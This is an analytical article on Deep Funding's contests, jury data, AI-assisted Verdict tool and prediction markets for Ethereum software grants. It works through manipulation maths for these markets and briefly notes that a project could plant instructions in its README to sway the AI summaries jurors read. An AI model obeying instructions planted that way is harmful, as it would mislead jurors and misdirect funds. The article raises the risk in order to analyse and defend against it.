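Squaring gives large errors a lot of influence. By autumn 2025 the organisers were also running a betting version of the contest, which instead used the Huber loss. This squares small errors but penalises large ones only in proportion to their size. The contest on Pond kept the squared rule until 2026. According to i-anasop, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, the organisers then calculated a set of weights from the jury's answers and scored each model by adding up the absolute differences between its weights and the jury's.

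The two contest rules can disagree about which model is better. Here each scores three models on the answers above:

| Model's weights for A, B and C | Squared log error (2025) | Sum of absolute differences (2026) | Money sent to the wrong project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66%, 21%, 13% | 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| 70%, 25%, 5% | 0.85 | 0.16 | 8% |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.36 | 0.32 | 16% |

The 2025 rule ranks the last model above the middle one because the middle one makes A worth 14 times as much as C, when the juror said 4 times. The 2026 rule ranks the middle model higher because it misdirects a smaller share of the money. That share is half the sum of the differences, since each misdirected dollar is counted twice, once for the project that gains it and once for the project that loses it. The newer rule fits the purpose of a fund better, but it gives modellers little reason to get small projects right.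 A library that deserves 0.2% of the money and gets nothing adds only 0.002 to a model's score.

### The trial run

The organisers made the task much smaller before they used a model to divide any money. The trial covered 45 repositories belonging to three groups of Ethereum developers. Gitcoin reports that the trial drew 30 entries, and that the winning model's weights determined how the funds were divided through Drips, a payment service. Its account does not include the amount.

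Contestants described their methods in a forum thread, *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* (2025). Only those who published a write-up could claim part of a $30,000 prize pool, and the organisers set aside another $20,000 for people who improved the contest. A committee judged the write-ups mainly on insight, and later gave $2,000 each to five of them and $500 to a sixth. Accurate models earned separate prizes.

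The methods varied widely in the information they used:

| Method | Information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Jurors' published answers | Good enough for the top three, by Gasquez's estimate |
| Machine learning on project data | GitHub statistics and project descriptions | Poor on answers it had not seen |
| Graph neural network, which learns from links between projects | Project data and jurors' answers | Top ten on the provisional leaderboard, no points on the final one |
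| Panel of nine language models | The models' own comparisons | First on the public leaderboard for most of the contest |
| Simulated jurors | A separate persona for each juror | Special $500 prize for the idea |

David Gasquez, who won one of the $2,000 prizes, built the panel. He gave language models from several companies web search tools, had them compare two repositories at a time, and collected 612 comparisons. The panel did well without using any of the jury's answers, and adding those answers did not improve its score. This is encouraging for distilled judgment because it suggests that models can predict a jury's answers without being given any of them.

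But the trial was a weak test of whether AI can extend a jury's judgment to new cases. The published answers covered 321 pairs among 47 projects, about 30% of all possible pairs, and every project in the contest had some human data. A short program could find the weights that fitted those answers. duemelin, another contestant in the thread, did this with 374 answers and no outside information. Gasquez pointed out that this method "doesn't generalize at all", because it can't give a weight to a project that no juror has judged. The original plan needed weights for thousands of such projects.

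Committee members also disagreed in their comments about what the models were for. One judge criticised the simulated jurors as "gaming the system", saying the goal was to calculate what repositories were worth. Another criticised a different entry for trying to do better than the jurors instead of mimicking them. The second judge was right under the contest's scoring, because a model that valued repositories more accurately than the jury would lose to one that copied the jury's mistakes.

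Contestants could also improve their chances by entering more than once. Yeung and colleagues worried that contestants would submit several models and collect the prize for whichever happened to be accurate. One prize-winning team described creating dummy accounts and fitting its model to the leaderboard. This was one reason the organisers moved to a betting market, where contestants must stake money on every extra prediction.

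### How many answers the jury gave

Published counts of the jury's work range from 407 to 700. They mostly refer to different dates and subsets:

| Count | Date or file | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 611 | 24 December 2024 to 31 March 2025 | 402 answers about core projects and 209 about dependencies |
| About 650 | Roughly the first nine months | A rounded total for the original tool, from 45 jurors |
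| 628 | Public file | Answers used in the trial |
| 407 | Contestants' file | The part of the 628 used for training and the public leaderboard |
| 700 | Late 2025 | Comparisons of the 45 core repositories, including some not yet published |

A third of the 611 answers concern dependencies, so the 611 are not just an early portion of the 700. If all of Gitcoin's 700 compare core projects, about 300 must have come after March. The reported number of jurors for the 611 answers is 51, more than the 45 in the later total. The 51 is the sum of 30 people who judged core projects and 21 who judged dependencies, so it probably counts some people twice. The 650 is dated too loosely to match exactly with the other counts. Gasquez's 612 comparisons are unrelated to these counts because language models made them.

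The final ranking depended on the 221 answers in the public file that contestants had not seen. The organisers had promised to split each juror's answers equally between training, the public leaderboard and the hidden test, but one team complained that they had not done so. It found one juror with eight answers on the training side and two on the test side, and another whose answers were split about evenly between the two.

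Hidden answers also protect the fund from a modeller who wants to help a friend. If she multiplied the weight of a friend's project by ten, in a contest with 221 hidden answers and 45 projects, that project would appear in about ten comparisons. Under the squared rule, the inflated weight would add around 0.24 to her average error, and she could easily lose first place. With 500 spot checks and 5,000 repositories, the project would probably not appear at all, and a single appearance would add only about 0.01. Unless the jury grows too, the contest becomes easier to rig as it approaches the size at which it would be most useful.

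### How reliable the jury was

By March 2025, exactly two jurors had judged each of 60 pairs of core projects, and they picked the same winner 63% of the time. On 28 pairs of dependencies, they agreed 89% of the time. Jurors choosing at random would agree half the time. With so few pairs, the true rates could be anywhere from about 51% to 74% for core projects and from 73% to 96% for dependencies.

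Dependencies were easier to compare because they differ more in importance. A library that protects users' keys clearly matters more than one that formats text, while the core projects are all important. If each pair has a right answer and jurors make mistakes independently and equally often, 63% agreement means each juror is right about three times in four, and 89% means about 94%. The assumption that each pair has a right answer is doubtful for core projects, since two experts can value different things without either being wrong.

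Jurors who took longer over a comparison did not reach clearly different verdicts. The median juror spent 2.8 minutes on a pair of core projects and 1.3 minutes on a pair of dependencies. These times are rough because they are the gaps between consecutive answers and include any time spent typing or away from the screen.

Jurors had more difficulty saying how much better a project was than saying which was better, as Cervone had found at Optimism. Gasquez found no juror who preferred A to B, B to C and then C to A. But jurors' ratios were often inconsistent, as when a juror rated A at 3 times B and B at 2 times C, but A at only 2 times C instead of 6.

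Allan Niemerg, in *Lessons from Building Verdict*, reports that the median ratio jurors gave was 5, while the weights that best reconciled all their answers implied a median ratio of only 1.8. He concludes that jurors exaggerated differences by a factor of about three. Some probably did, but disagreement alone would produce much of the same gap. If three quarters of jurors say A is worth 5 times B and the rest say the reverse, averaging the logarithms gives a ratio of 2.2, even if every juror reported their opinion accurately. The gap is therefore poor evidence that jurors misstated their views, though it does show that the final weights were much flatter than most individual answers.

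A few extreme answers had the opposite effect. One juror rated Solidity at 999 times the value of Remix, a tool for writing Solidity programs. Combined with the other answers, this rating gave Solidity roughly a quarter of all the funding. In the three-project example, changing the last answer from 4 to 999 raises A's share from 66% to 95% and cuts C's from 13% to 0.5%. The juror may have meant only "vastly more", and the original tool never showed jurors how their answers would affect the grants.

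A single juror's answers could together have almost as much effect. When Gasquez removed one person's 17 answers, about 4% of the contestants' file, the projects' weights changed by an average of 34%. Removing any other juror's answers changed them by less than 6%. In a token vote, a person needs a large holding to have that much influence, but this juror had it because they tended to give large numbers.

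duemelin's fit gives an idea of the overall noise. The weights that matched the 374 answers best still had an average squared error of 4.22, which corresponds to missing jurors' ratios by a typical factor of about eight. Extreme answers account for some of that. Still, no model could do better on those answers with a single set of weights, so small differences between the leading models may have been mostly luck.

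In a later critique on his website, also titled *Deep Funding*, Gasquez says that the formula used to combine jurors' answers has a very large effect on both modellers' rewards and projects' grants. In the pilot, the Huber loss gave about 30% of the weight to the repository that holds proposals for changing Ethereum, a share that jurors thought unreasonable. duemelin's least-squares fit gave it 17%. The two calculations may have used different answers, so the formula may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the formula, which few people would think to question, could affect a project's grant more than the opinions of several jurors.

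One remedy is to ask jurors only which project is better. The organisers considered this but kept the ratios because they feared that it would make grants nearly equal, which would reward teams for splitting one project into several repositories. Gasquez suggests fixing the shape of the distribution in advance and letting jurors and models decide only the order. Under Zipf's law, for example, the second project gets half as much as the first and the third gets a third as much as the first, so A, B and C would receive 55%, 27% and 18%. No juror could then move a quarter of the fund with one number, but the organisers would have to decide how unequal the grants should be before anyone had looked at the projects.

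None of this tests whether the jury's weights were right. Gasquez notes that Deep Funding has no process for checking weights once they are set, and asks why the organisers don't just pay projects according to the jury's comparisons. For 45 core projects, paying them that way would have been easier and perhaps just as good. The case for using models is stronger for the thousands of dependencies that a jury will never assess.

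### Verdict gives jurors an AI adviser

Niemerg, who had won the $500 prize for his simulated jurors, spent late 2025 building a new jury tool called Verdict for the next round, which covered 98 core projects. Jurors choose the three projects they consider most valuable, receive seven others at random, and then compare pairs. Next to each pair, Verdict shows an AI-written summary of both projects and a recommendation with a winner, a ratio and a short explanation. Jurors can skip a pair they know too little about.

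For dependencies, Verdict replaces pairwise comparisons with a single table of everything a maintainer's project uses. An AI fills in the weights first, and the maintainer changes the ones she disagrees with.

Jurors praised the summaries more than any other feature, and with their help several compared projects that they might otherwise have skipped. Under the old system, maintainers had to choose between long lists of mostly irrelevant packages. With Verdict, they could correct perhaps four to seven entries in a table of 70. Several said the AI had found the three to five most important dependencies in nearly every case. One maintainer supplied knowledge the AI lacked, raising the weights of two dependencies because of planned work on Ethereum.

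The drawback is that the jury no longer works independently of the AI. Suppose a model would agree with unaided jurors 60% of the time. If jurors accept its recommendation without thinking on half the pairs and judge the other half for themselves, the recorded agreement rises to 80%. The model would score much higher in the contest without having improved, and it might beat a rival that agreed with unaided jurors 70% of the time.

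The recommendations also had little independence. Niemerg first tried imitating the ten most active jurors, but the simulated jurors tended to favour whichever project came first and to answer "5 times" whatever the evidence. He then gave the model a ranking Gasquez had prepared and instructed it to disagree with it less than 10% of the time. The ranking appears to come from comparisons by language models like those Gasquez had used in the contest. The summaries reflected the ranking too, because the prompt included each project's rank and examples of how the language should change with importance. A juror who ignored the recommendation and read only the "factual" paragraph would still have been exposed to some of the ranking.

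Niemerg also invited earlier contestants to supply models that would advise jurors, but none had done so by the time he wrote. If one had, the contest could have scored that model against answers it had influenced. Applicants could also exploit the summaries, which draw on each repository's own introductory file. A project could plant instructions in that file and reach every juror who saw its summary.

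Entrants in the 2026 contest noticed that the AI's weights could help predict the jury's. They had to divide credit among 3,677 dependencies of 83 core projects, and the organisers had published the jury's weights for only three of the 83. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Anas guessed that most jurors would edit only a few of the weights Verdict had filled in, so he used those as his main predictor. Another entrant in the thread trained a model on 45 kinds of data. A dependency's rank in Verdict's list accounted for 60% of the model's predictive gain, and the entrant described the result as "essentially a rank-calibrator".

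A third entrant, Ash, spent over two months on the problem. His best general-purpose model combined 22 measures, including how many files in each project used a given dependency. On the three projects with published answers, its weights differed from the jury's by a total of 1.09. Anas calculated a total error of 1.04 for the weights Verdict had filled in. If both men calculated the error the same way, Ash's model did no better than the AI's starting point. The scores don't show whether Verdict's AI assessed the projects well or jurors simply left most of its numbers unchanged.

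They do suggest that the jurors were not just clicking "accept". A total of 1.04 over three projects means the jury moved about 17% of the credit away from where the AI had put it. Some of that movement may have been very informative. The jury gave 11% of the credit for Hardhat, a toolkit for Ethereum developers, to a small library called immer. Ash's model had given it 4%, because every set of language-model ratings he had collected marked immer as minor and easy to replace. When he checked, he found that much of Hardhat depended on immer. Asking several models would not have exposed this error, since they all made it.

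Ash later lowered his public score from 0.36 to 0.075 by studying the three projects' published weights and writing new prompts. Anas simply entered those weights. Because the weights were public, good scores on these projects meant little, and only jury data that remained hidden could be used to judge which model was better.

Verdict could hide its recommendation until the juror has answered, which would restore an independent check and keep much of the tool's usefulness. The juror could then revise the answer, and Verdict would store both versions. Deep Funding would score the models using only the unaided answers, and the revised ones would show how often the AI's explanation changed an expert's mind. It would be simpler to show recommendations to a random half of jurors and compare the two groups. Neither method would work as well for dependency tables, because maintainers found it hard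 to start from a blank page.

### Which dependencies the jury sees

A maintainer can correct only the dependencies that appear in her table, so the program that draws up the list also has some control over the money. The raw data for the 98 core projects held 13,099 links, most of them to packages that a project never used directly but that its own dependencies had pulled in. Niemerg had GPT-4o-mini search each project's code for signs of direct use, which took hours and cost about $10 to $15.

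He reports that the model classed roughly 79% of the links as unused or indirect, which left 5,314. These figures are inconsistent, because going from 13,099 links to 5,314 is a cut of 59%, and a 79% cut would have left about 2,750. Perhaps the 79% and the 5,314 come from different stages of the work, or perhaps about 2,500 links that the model had rejected stayed on the list.

The missing error rate matters more than the discrepancy, because a useful package that the filter removes gets no money, and the maintainer may never notice it is missing. A useless package that stays on the list only wastes a few seconds of her time. The organisers could estimate how often the filter removes useful packages by asking maintainers to check a random sample of the removed links.

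A second AI process set the starting weights for the remaining links. For each core project, it chose about five random pairs per dependency. The model had to make the best case for each side of a pair before naming a winner and a ratio. The criteria were how much of the project relied on the dependency, what would break without it, how hard it would be to replace, how much work it had saved, and how much of the job it did by itself. The program then fitted weights to all the answers using the Huber loss, much as the contest did with human answers.

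### Finding enough jurors

Better software did not bring in more jurors. Verdict opened to the public in December 2025, and Buterin shared the announcement. After about three months, roughly 50 people had logged in and 20 had finished. Most of the useful answers came from people contacted personally by Devansh Mehta, who leads the programme. Almost all the judgments on dependencies came from his in-person sessions or calls with maintainers. Niemerg concluded that the main obstacle was motivation.

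Gitcoin counted about 200 comparisons of core projects at one stage of the round. Each comparison covers two projects, so the 98 projects averaged about four comparisons each, and one careless answer can badly distort a result when only three others offset it. A committee of three people, including Mehta, decides which answers count and accepts only those with strong written reasons. This might have caught the 999-fold answer, but it also means that Mehta recruits jurors, coaches many of them and helps decide whether to use their answers. Gitcoin acknowledges that the committee has significant power and calls its present membership a stopgap.

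Niemerg proposes funding a project only if someone associated with it completes the jury process. If all 98 projects complied, the round would have nearly five times as many jurors and about 980 comparisons, with each project appearing in 20 on average. These jurors would also know the software well. The burden would be modest for most teams, since each juror answers 13 questions that take 2 to 20 minutes each, for a total of between half an hour and a little over four hours.

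The drawback is that every juror would have money at stake. For example, a maintainer whose project is due $5,000 could keep $4,750 instead of $4,000 by persuading the organisers that its originality is 0.95 rather than 0.8, and her project's dependencies would lose the difference. She could also underrate close rivals. Barring jurors from judging their own project or its competitors would help, but a project's maintainers are often the only people who understand its dependencies.

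A biased jury would bias the models. Yeung and colleagues point out that if forecasters know jurors' biases, their predictions will reflect those biases as well as the projects' merits. They suggest keeping jurors' identities secret until trading ends, which would be impossible if everyone knew that each funded project had supplied a juror. Gasquez wants jurors to be public so that they build a reputation for good judgment, but a juror may be reluctant to give a colleague's project a low rating in public.

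People who take part only to qualify for a grant also have little reason to think hard, and Verdict makes it easy for them to agree with the AI on every question. The round could end up with five times as many answers but hardly any more human judgment. Paying jurors for their time, with a bonus for well-argued answers, would give people without a project in the round a reason to take part. At $100 each, 98 jurors would cost $9,800, or under 3% of the round's $350,000.

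Gasquez lists among the system's goals that a project should not have to take part in the process to receive money. Requiring participation would most disadvantage projects with nobody to spare. A library that thousands of programs use may have a single volunteer maintainer who never reads funding forums, and Buterin proposed the dependency graph partly to get money to such projects.

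## Deep Funding in Gitcoin's 24th round: market prices set the grants

In Deep Funding's trial run, the contest's winning model divided the money. For Gitcoin's 24th round, which opened in October 2025, the organisers instead used prediction markets on Seer, a betting platform. Traders would bet on how a human jury would value each software project, and the final prices would determine each project's share of $350,000 from Gitcoin and the Ethereum Foundation.

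A prediction market can forecast a quantity as well as a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose a token will pay $1 times the share of credit that the jury gives a software library. If a trader expects the jury to give the library 2%, she expects each token to pay 2 cents, so she can buy at 1 cent and expect a profit. Her buying raises the price, and she stops when it reaches about 2 cents. If a second trader has evidence that 2% is too high, he can profit by selling.

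Every trade needs someone to take the other side, and small markets often have nobody willing. Seer's markets use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. A sponsor supplies the money it trades with, called liquidity, and tends to lose some of it to traders who know more than the opening price reflected, in effect paying them for their information.

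### Why the organisers moved to a market

Yeung and colleagues say the market discouraged duplicate entries and also let traders skip projects they had no opinion about, whereas contestants had to weigh every project. They add that reopening the market regularly could keep the weights current with less manual work. Their long-term goal is a single address to which anyone can send money for Ethereum, with the market determining how it is divided.

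They also wanted grants to differ more in size. Yeung and colleagues complain that Grow the Pie, an analytics site, received as much as Protocol Guild in one earlier funding round. Protocol Guild covers the teams behind Ethereum's core software. *Gitcoin OSS Domain*, the proposal for the new round, argued that judging individual code repositories would make a project's brand matter less. It reserved Deep Funding for established repositories and offered newer projects a separate quadratic round of $200,000.

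### How 98 projects got in

| Route into the round | Projects |
|---|---|
| Carried over from the trial without new checks | 44 |
| Chosen by the trial's winning model and kept by people | 53 |
| Added by hand: the organisers' own repository | 1 |

Gitcoin describes eligibility as "primarily algorithmic or model-based", which is true of the new entrants but only of just over half the full list. Gitcoin wanted to reduce organisers' discretion after those running an earlier quadratic round caused a dispute by leaving out genuine applicants. People still supplied the 201 candidates, through an open call and experts' suggestions, and later removed 27 of the 80 the model picked.

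The model's 121 rejections may have mattered more than its selections, because traders can correct an opening price that the model set too low, but they cannot bet on a project outside the market. Grow the Pie had split its code across three repositories, and none scored high enough to qualify on its own. Gitcoin has suggested grouping related repositories in future.

For later rounds, the organisers are considering a limit of 128 projects and a bond that applicants would pay to enter and could lose if the market valued their project too low. The bond would discourage frivolous entries without needing a committee to screen them, but a volunteer who maintains a useful library might not be able to afford it.

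### Three markets for one grant

| Market | Question for the jury | What the tokens pay |
|---|---|---|
| Core projects | How much of the credit for Ethereum does each project deserve? | The jury's share for that project |
| Originality | How much of its credit should a project keep? | "UP" pays the jury's score, and "DOWN" pays the rest of the dollar |
| Dependencies | How should the software it relies on divide the remainder? | The jury's share for that dependency |

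Gitcoin explains the payout with a hypothetical example using go-ethereum, a program for running Ethereum. If go-ethereum's price in the first market were 10%, it would receive $35,000. At an originality of 80%, it would keep $28,000 and pass $7,000 to its dependencies, divided according to the third market. When Gitcoin published the example, go-ethereum's actual price was 3.1%, or about $10,850, and only Foundry had a higher price, at 3.3%.

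The jury cannot assess every project, so Yeung and colleagues designed tokens that pay only if the jury assesses the project they represent. For originality, a dollar would buy a set of 98 tokens, one for each project. If the jury assessed 20 projects, those 20 tokens would pay 5 cents each and the other 78 would pay nothing. A trader can split any token into UP and DOWN parts and trade them. She has a reason to price every project because, as with Buterin's expert panel, she doesn't know which ones will be assessed. If the jury assessed fewer projects, each token would be less likely to pay but would pay more, so the average reward for studying a typical project would stay the same.

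This works only if traders cannot predict which projects the jury will assess. Most of the dependency judgments came from Mehta's sessions with maintainers, so a trader who knew which maintainers had taken part could study their dependencies and ignore the rest.

### What the trial market showed

The organisers had tested a market alongside the earlier contest on 45 projects. Traders staked over $10,000. Sponsors put in about $44,000 of liquidity and got back about $38,000. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three made a small loss. Gitcoin does not give a result for the other two.

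Gitcoin took these results as good news for a system in which people profit by making accurate judgments. The sponsors' loss is modest evidence that trading made the prices more accurate, because traders as a group usually take money from an automated market maker by moving prices closer to the final answer. The loss also helps to explain the traders' profits, since the $6,000 went to them. But contest entrants already had 407 of the jury's answers, so a trader among them could have made money by fitting weights to those answers. The trial also could not test whether projects would game the market, because its prices did not set the grants and projects had nothing to gain by distorting them.

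Gitcoin's status report recorded only about $1,500 in trades in the new round, less than half a percent of the money the prices were meant to divide. Where nobody trades, the opening price becomes the grant, so AI has in effect set it. For the dependencies, the opening prices came from a language model's comparisons. The organisers had prepared for low participation. *Lessons from Building Verdict* says that well-chosen opening prices would protect the sponsors' liquidity and give reasonable results even if few people took part.

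The 2026 modelling contest provides one rough check on the market's prices. Ash, who posted his methods in the same forum thread as Anas, entered the prices and scored an error of 0.388. On the scored projects, the prices would have sent about 19% of the money to different projects than the jury's weights would have. Another contestant's baseline from the trial data had an error of 0.430 (about 21%), and Ash's best model before the organisers published any jury weights had an error of 0.250 (about 13%).

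So the market apparently did a little better than the old data and worse than a good model. But the comparison favours the model, because Ash had tried many versions against the same leaderboard. It also doesn't show how well the prices would have done with more trading.

### Does gaming only enrich other traders?

Gitcoin argues that attempts to cheat strengthen the market. In its example, a project buys its own UP tokens until the price reaches 100%, to keep its whole grant. The jury then sets originality at 80%, so each UP token pays 80 cents. The project loses up to 20 cents on each, and anyone who bought DOWN tokens for less than 20 cents makes a profit.

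The example leaves out the grant. If the price is still 100% when the round ends, the project keeps money that should have gone to its dependencies, and that money can be more than the project lost on the tokens.

The trade-off is easiest to calculate for a market maker that follows a logarithmic scoring rule, a standard design in which a number b sets how much money it takes to move the price. If the jury's value is p and a project pushes the price from p to q, its expected loss on the tokens is

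b × KL(p‖q) = b × [p ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))]

KL measures how far q is from p. The project's grant rises by F × (q − p), where F is the project's credit in dollars before it passes any on. The profit is highest when F = b(q − p) ÷ (q(1 − q)).

For example, a project with F = $10,000 and p = 80%, in a market with b = $5,000, would gain most by pushing the price to about 93%. It would spend about $5,250 on UP tokens and get back $4,800 when the jury confirms 80%, losing about $450. Its grant would rise by $1,300, for a net gain of about $850.

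| Liquidity (b) | Price after an honest $500 purchase of UP | Best push | Rise in grant | Loss on tokens | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 88% | 98% | $1,815 | $313 | $1,502 |
| $5,000 | 82% | 93% | $1,301 | $448 | $852 |
| $25,000 | 80.4% | 85% | $508 | $234 | $274 |

More liquidity makes cheating less profitable, but it also raises the cost for honest traders to correct prices. Gitcoin met this problem in practice, as prices hardly move with too much liquidity and swing wildly with too little. Because the sponsor funds the liquidity, its budget influences the grants.

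If nobody trades against it, pushing the price up by a small enough amount is always profitable, however much liquidity the market has. This is because the cost rises roughly with the square of the price change, while the gain is proportional to the change. In the $5,000 market, moving the price from 80% to 81% costs $1.60 and adds $100 to the grant.

The market for core projects could be even easier to game. With the same b, raising a project's weight from 1% to 2% of the $350,000 would cost about $16 and add $3,500 to its grant.

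Seer's markets used a different pricing rule, adapted from Uniswap's, in which the sponsor places its money within a chosen range of prices. Moving the price would cost more than these figures where the sponsor had placed a lot of money, and less where it had placed little. A small enough move would still cost little compared with the grant it brought in. Gitcoin has proposed looking at a variant of the logarithmic rule in which liquidity adjusts to the amount of trading.

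### When other traders push back

Suppose another trader knows that the jury will say 80%. When she sees the price at 93%, she spends about $750 on DOWN tokens, which returns it to 80%. She expects to earn the $450 that the project loses, and the project's grant does not rise. Gitcoin is right in this case, because the attempt only enriches her. If nobody corrects the price, the $450 goes to the liquidity sponsor and the project keeps its extra $1,300. The project can therefore expect to profit from the push unless the chance of a full correction is above about two thirds.

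Traders are less likely to correct small distortions. A push from 80% to 83% costs the project $15 and raises its grant by $300, but the trader who reverses it earns only $15, hardly enough to pay for an hour of studying the project. In the core-project example, she would have to tie up nearly $3,500 until settlement to earn $16. She also has to be confident about the jury's answer, and these jurors often disagreed.

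The dependencies have a direct reason to oppose the push because they lose the money. But if 70 of them share the $1,300 loss equally, each loses only about $19 and has little reason to trade if the others might do it. This is the free-rider problem that public-goods funding is supposed to solve. AI traders could help by monitoring thousands of small prices at very low cost, as Buterin hopes, but they would still need capital and a reliable forecast of the jury's decisions.

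If everyone knows when the market closes, a project can also wait until the last few minutes to push up its token's price, as Humpy's group did when casting its votes at Compound. Using each token's average price over several weeks would force the project to maintain the false price for longer and give opponents time to respond. A random closing time, revealed afterwards, would make a last-minute push risky.

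Subsidising traders weakens the penalty for being wrong. Seer offered trading credit to successful model builders, who could keep any profit and, after a loss, had to return only what was left. A trader who makes an even bet with $500 of credit gains if she wins and loses none of her own money if she doesn't, so she has a reason to take larger risks than she otherwise would. If a project's supporter received the credit and used it to push the project's price, Seer would bear the loss. The organisers could reduce this risk by barring traders from betting on projects they are connected with, though traders could easily evade the rule by using another account.

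### Who decides when the market is wrong

According to Gitcoin, the rules allow a juror's assessment to replace the market's weight if the price is very volatile or manipulation is suspected. The round's operators may also use their own judgment. Gitcoin gives the example of a set of models that assign a weight of zero to every project but one.

An override would defeat a crude attack, because the project would lose money on its tokens and gain no grant, but a three-point push would look like ordinary trading. Gitcoin gives no threshold for suspected manipulation, so an honest trader who moves a price a long way cannot be sure that the operators will accept it. The operators need some discretion, because a cheat could stay just under a precise threshold, but they could commit to publishing each override with the evidence for it.

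A team at the Ethereum Foundation ran the round with Seer. The Foundation was also a funder, and Seer also ran the market. Gitcoin's status report names the individuals as Mehta, Clément Lesaege and Verdict's builder, Niemerg. Gitcoin's *GG24 Domains and Allocations* says that voters had approved the funding area, with Deep Funding listed as one of its methods. That approval gives the operators a mandate to run the experiment, but it doesn't settle how they should use their discretion.

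A three-member committee has less visible control, because it accepts or rejects the jury's answers. Some filter is necessary because anyone with a name registered at ENS can submit judgments. The members are Mehta, Conor Svenson and Andrew Coathup, and two of the three must agree to add a new member.

Rejecting even one answer can change a result when the jury has given so few. Suppose four jurors compare a project with others that all deserve an equal share of the fund, about $3,600 each. One juror says the project is four times as valuable as the others, and the rest say twice, half and a quarter. Averaging the logarithms of these ratios rates the project equal to the others. If the committee rejects the answer of a quarter because it is badly argued, the project's rating rises to about 1.6 times that of the others. If traders foresee this, the price will rise and the grant will grow to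 about $5,600.

Svenson and Coathup come from the Dev Tools Guild, one of the three groups whose repositories entered from the trial without new checks. This is a conflict of interest, though it isn't evidence of unfair treatment, and people who know the software well will often have ties to it. Members could stand aside when an answer concerns their own group. They should also stay out of the market, because they know the answers that will settle the bets before other traders do.

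Gitcoin planned to publish the evaluations at the end of the round and to track what share the committee accepted. If the published file includes the rejected evaluations, anyone can recalculate the weights and see which projects gained from the committee's choices.

The operators' own repository raises a similar problem, because it skipped the model and the human check that the other new entrants had to pass. Gitcoin says the operators added it so that Deep Funding could support itself through its own mechanism. A funding system does need income, and the market could still give the repository a low price. One contestant in Anas's forum thread cut its weight by 10% and described it as "meta/contest tooling, not Ethereum infrastructure". An equal share of the fund would be about $3,600, a small sum that the operators could have taken as an openly stated fee.

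*GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* suggests a more cautious use of these markets. Organisers would receive three lists of grants, one from human reviewers, one from a model and one from a market, and choose the one they preferred. A distorted price would then do harm only if they chose the market's list. But organisers could pick the list that favoured their friends, so they would need to explain their choice.

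### Waiting for settlement

Gitcoin distributed the 24th round's quadratic grants by 13 November 2025, but Deep Funding took much longer. Its organisers had planned to work with projects on their dependencies between 15 December and 5 January, but jury answers were still coming in months later. Gitcoin said in a status report that the bets would settle and the grants would become final when the 25th round ended. It later announced the end of the programme that would have included that round, which left this timetable in doubt.

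On 3 June 2026 the organisers released the jury's weights for 50 of the 98 projects. One contestant copied them into his entry and reached the top of the public leaderboard with an error of almost zero. If the market was still open, a trader could also have used the weights to make nearly risk-free profits, and those 50 prices would have come to match the jury's weights. Only the other 48 prices could then have added any information. The contest for core projects closed on 19 June, and an entrant who posted afterwards was still waiting for the final ranking. The 3.3% for Foundry and 3.1% for go-ethereum are provisional prices, not final awards.

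The dependencies may get very little. If the core projects keep 80% of their credit on average, $70,000 will be left for 3,677 dependencies, or about $19 each. Most would receive less than that, because a few important libraries would receive much more. Many maintainers may not find it worth setting up a wallet to claim so little. Gitcoin intends to track how many claim their money.
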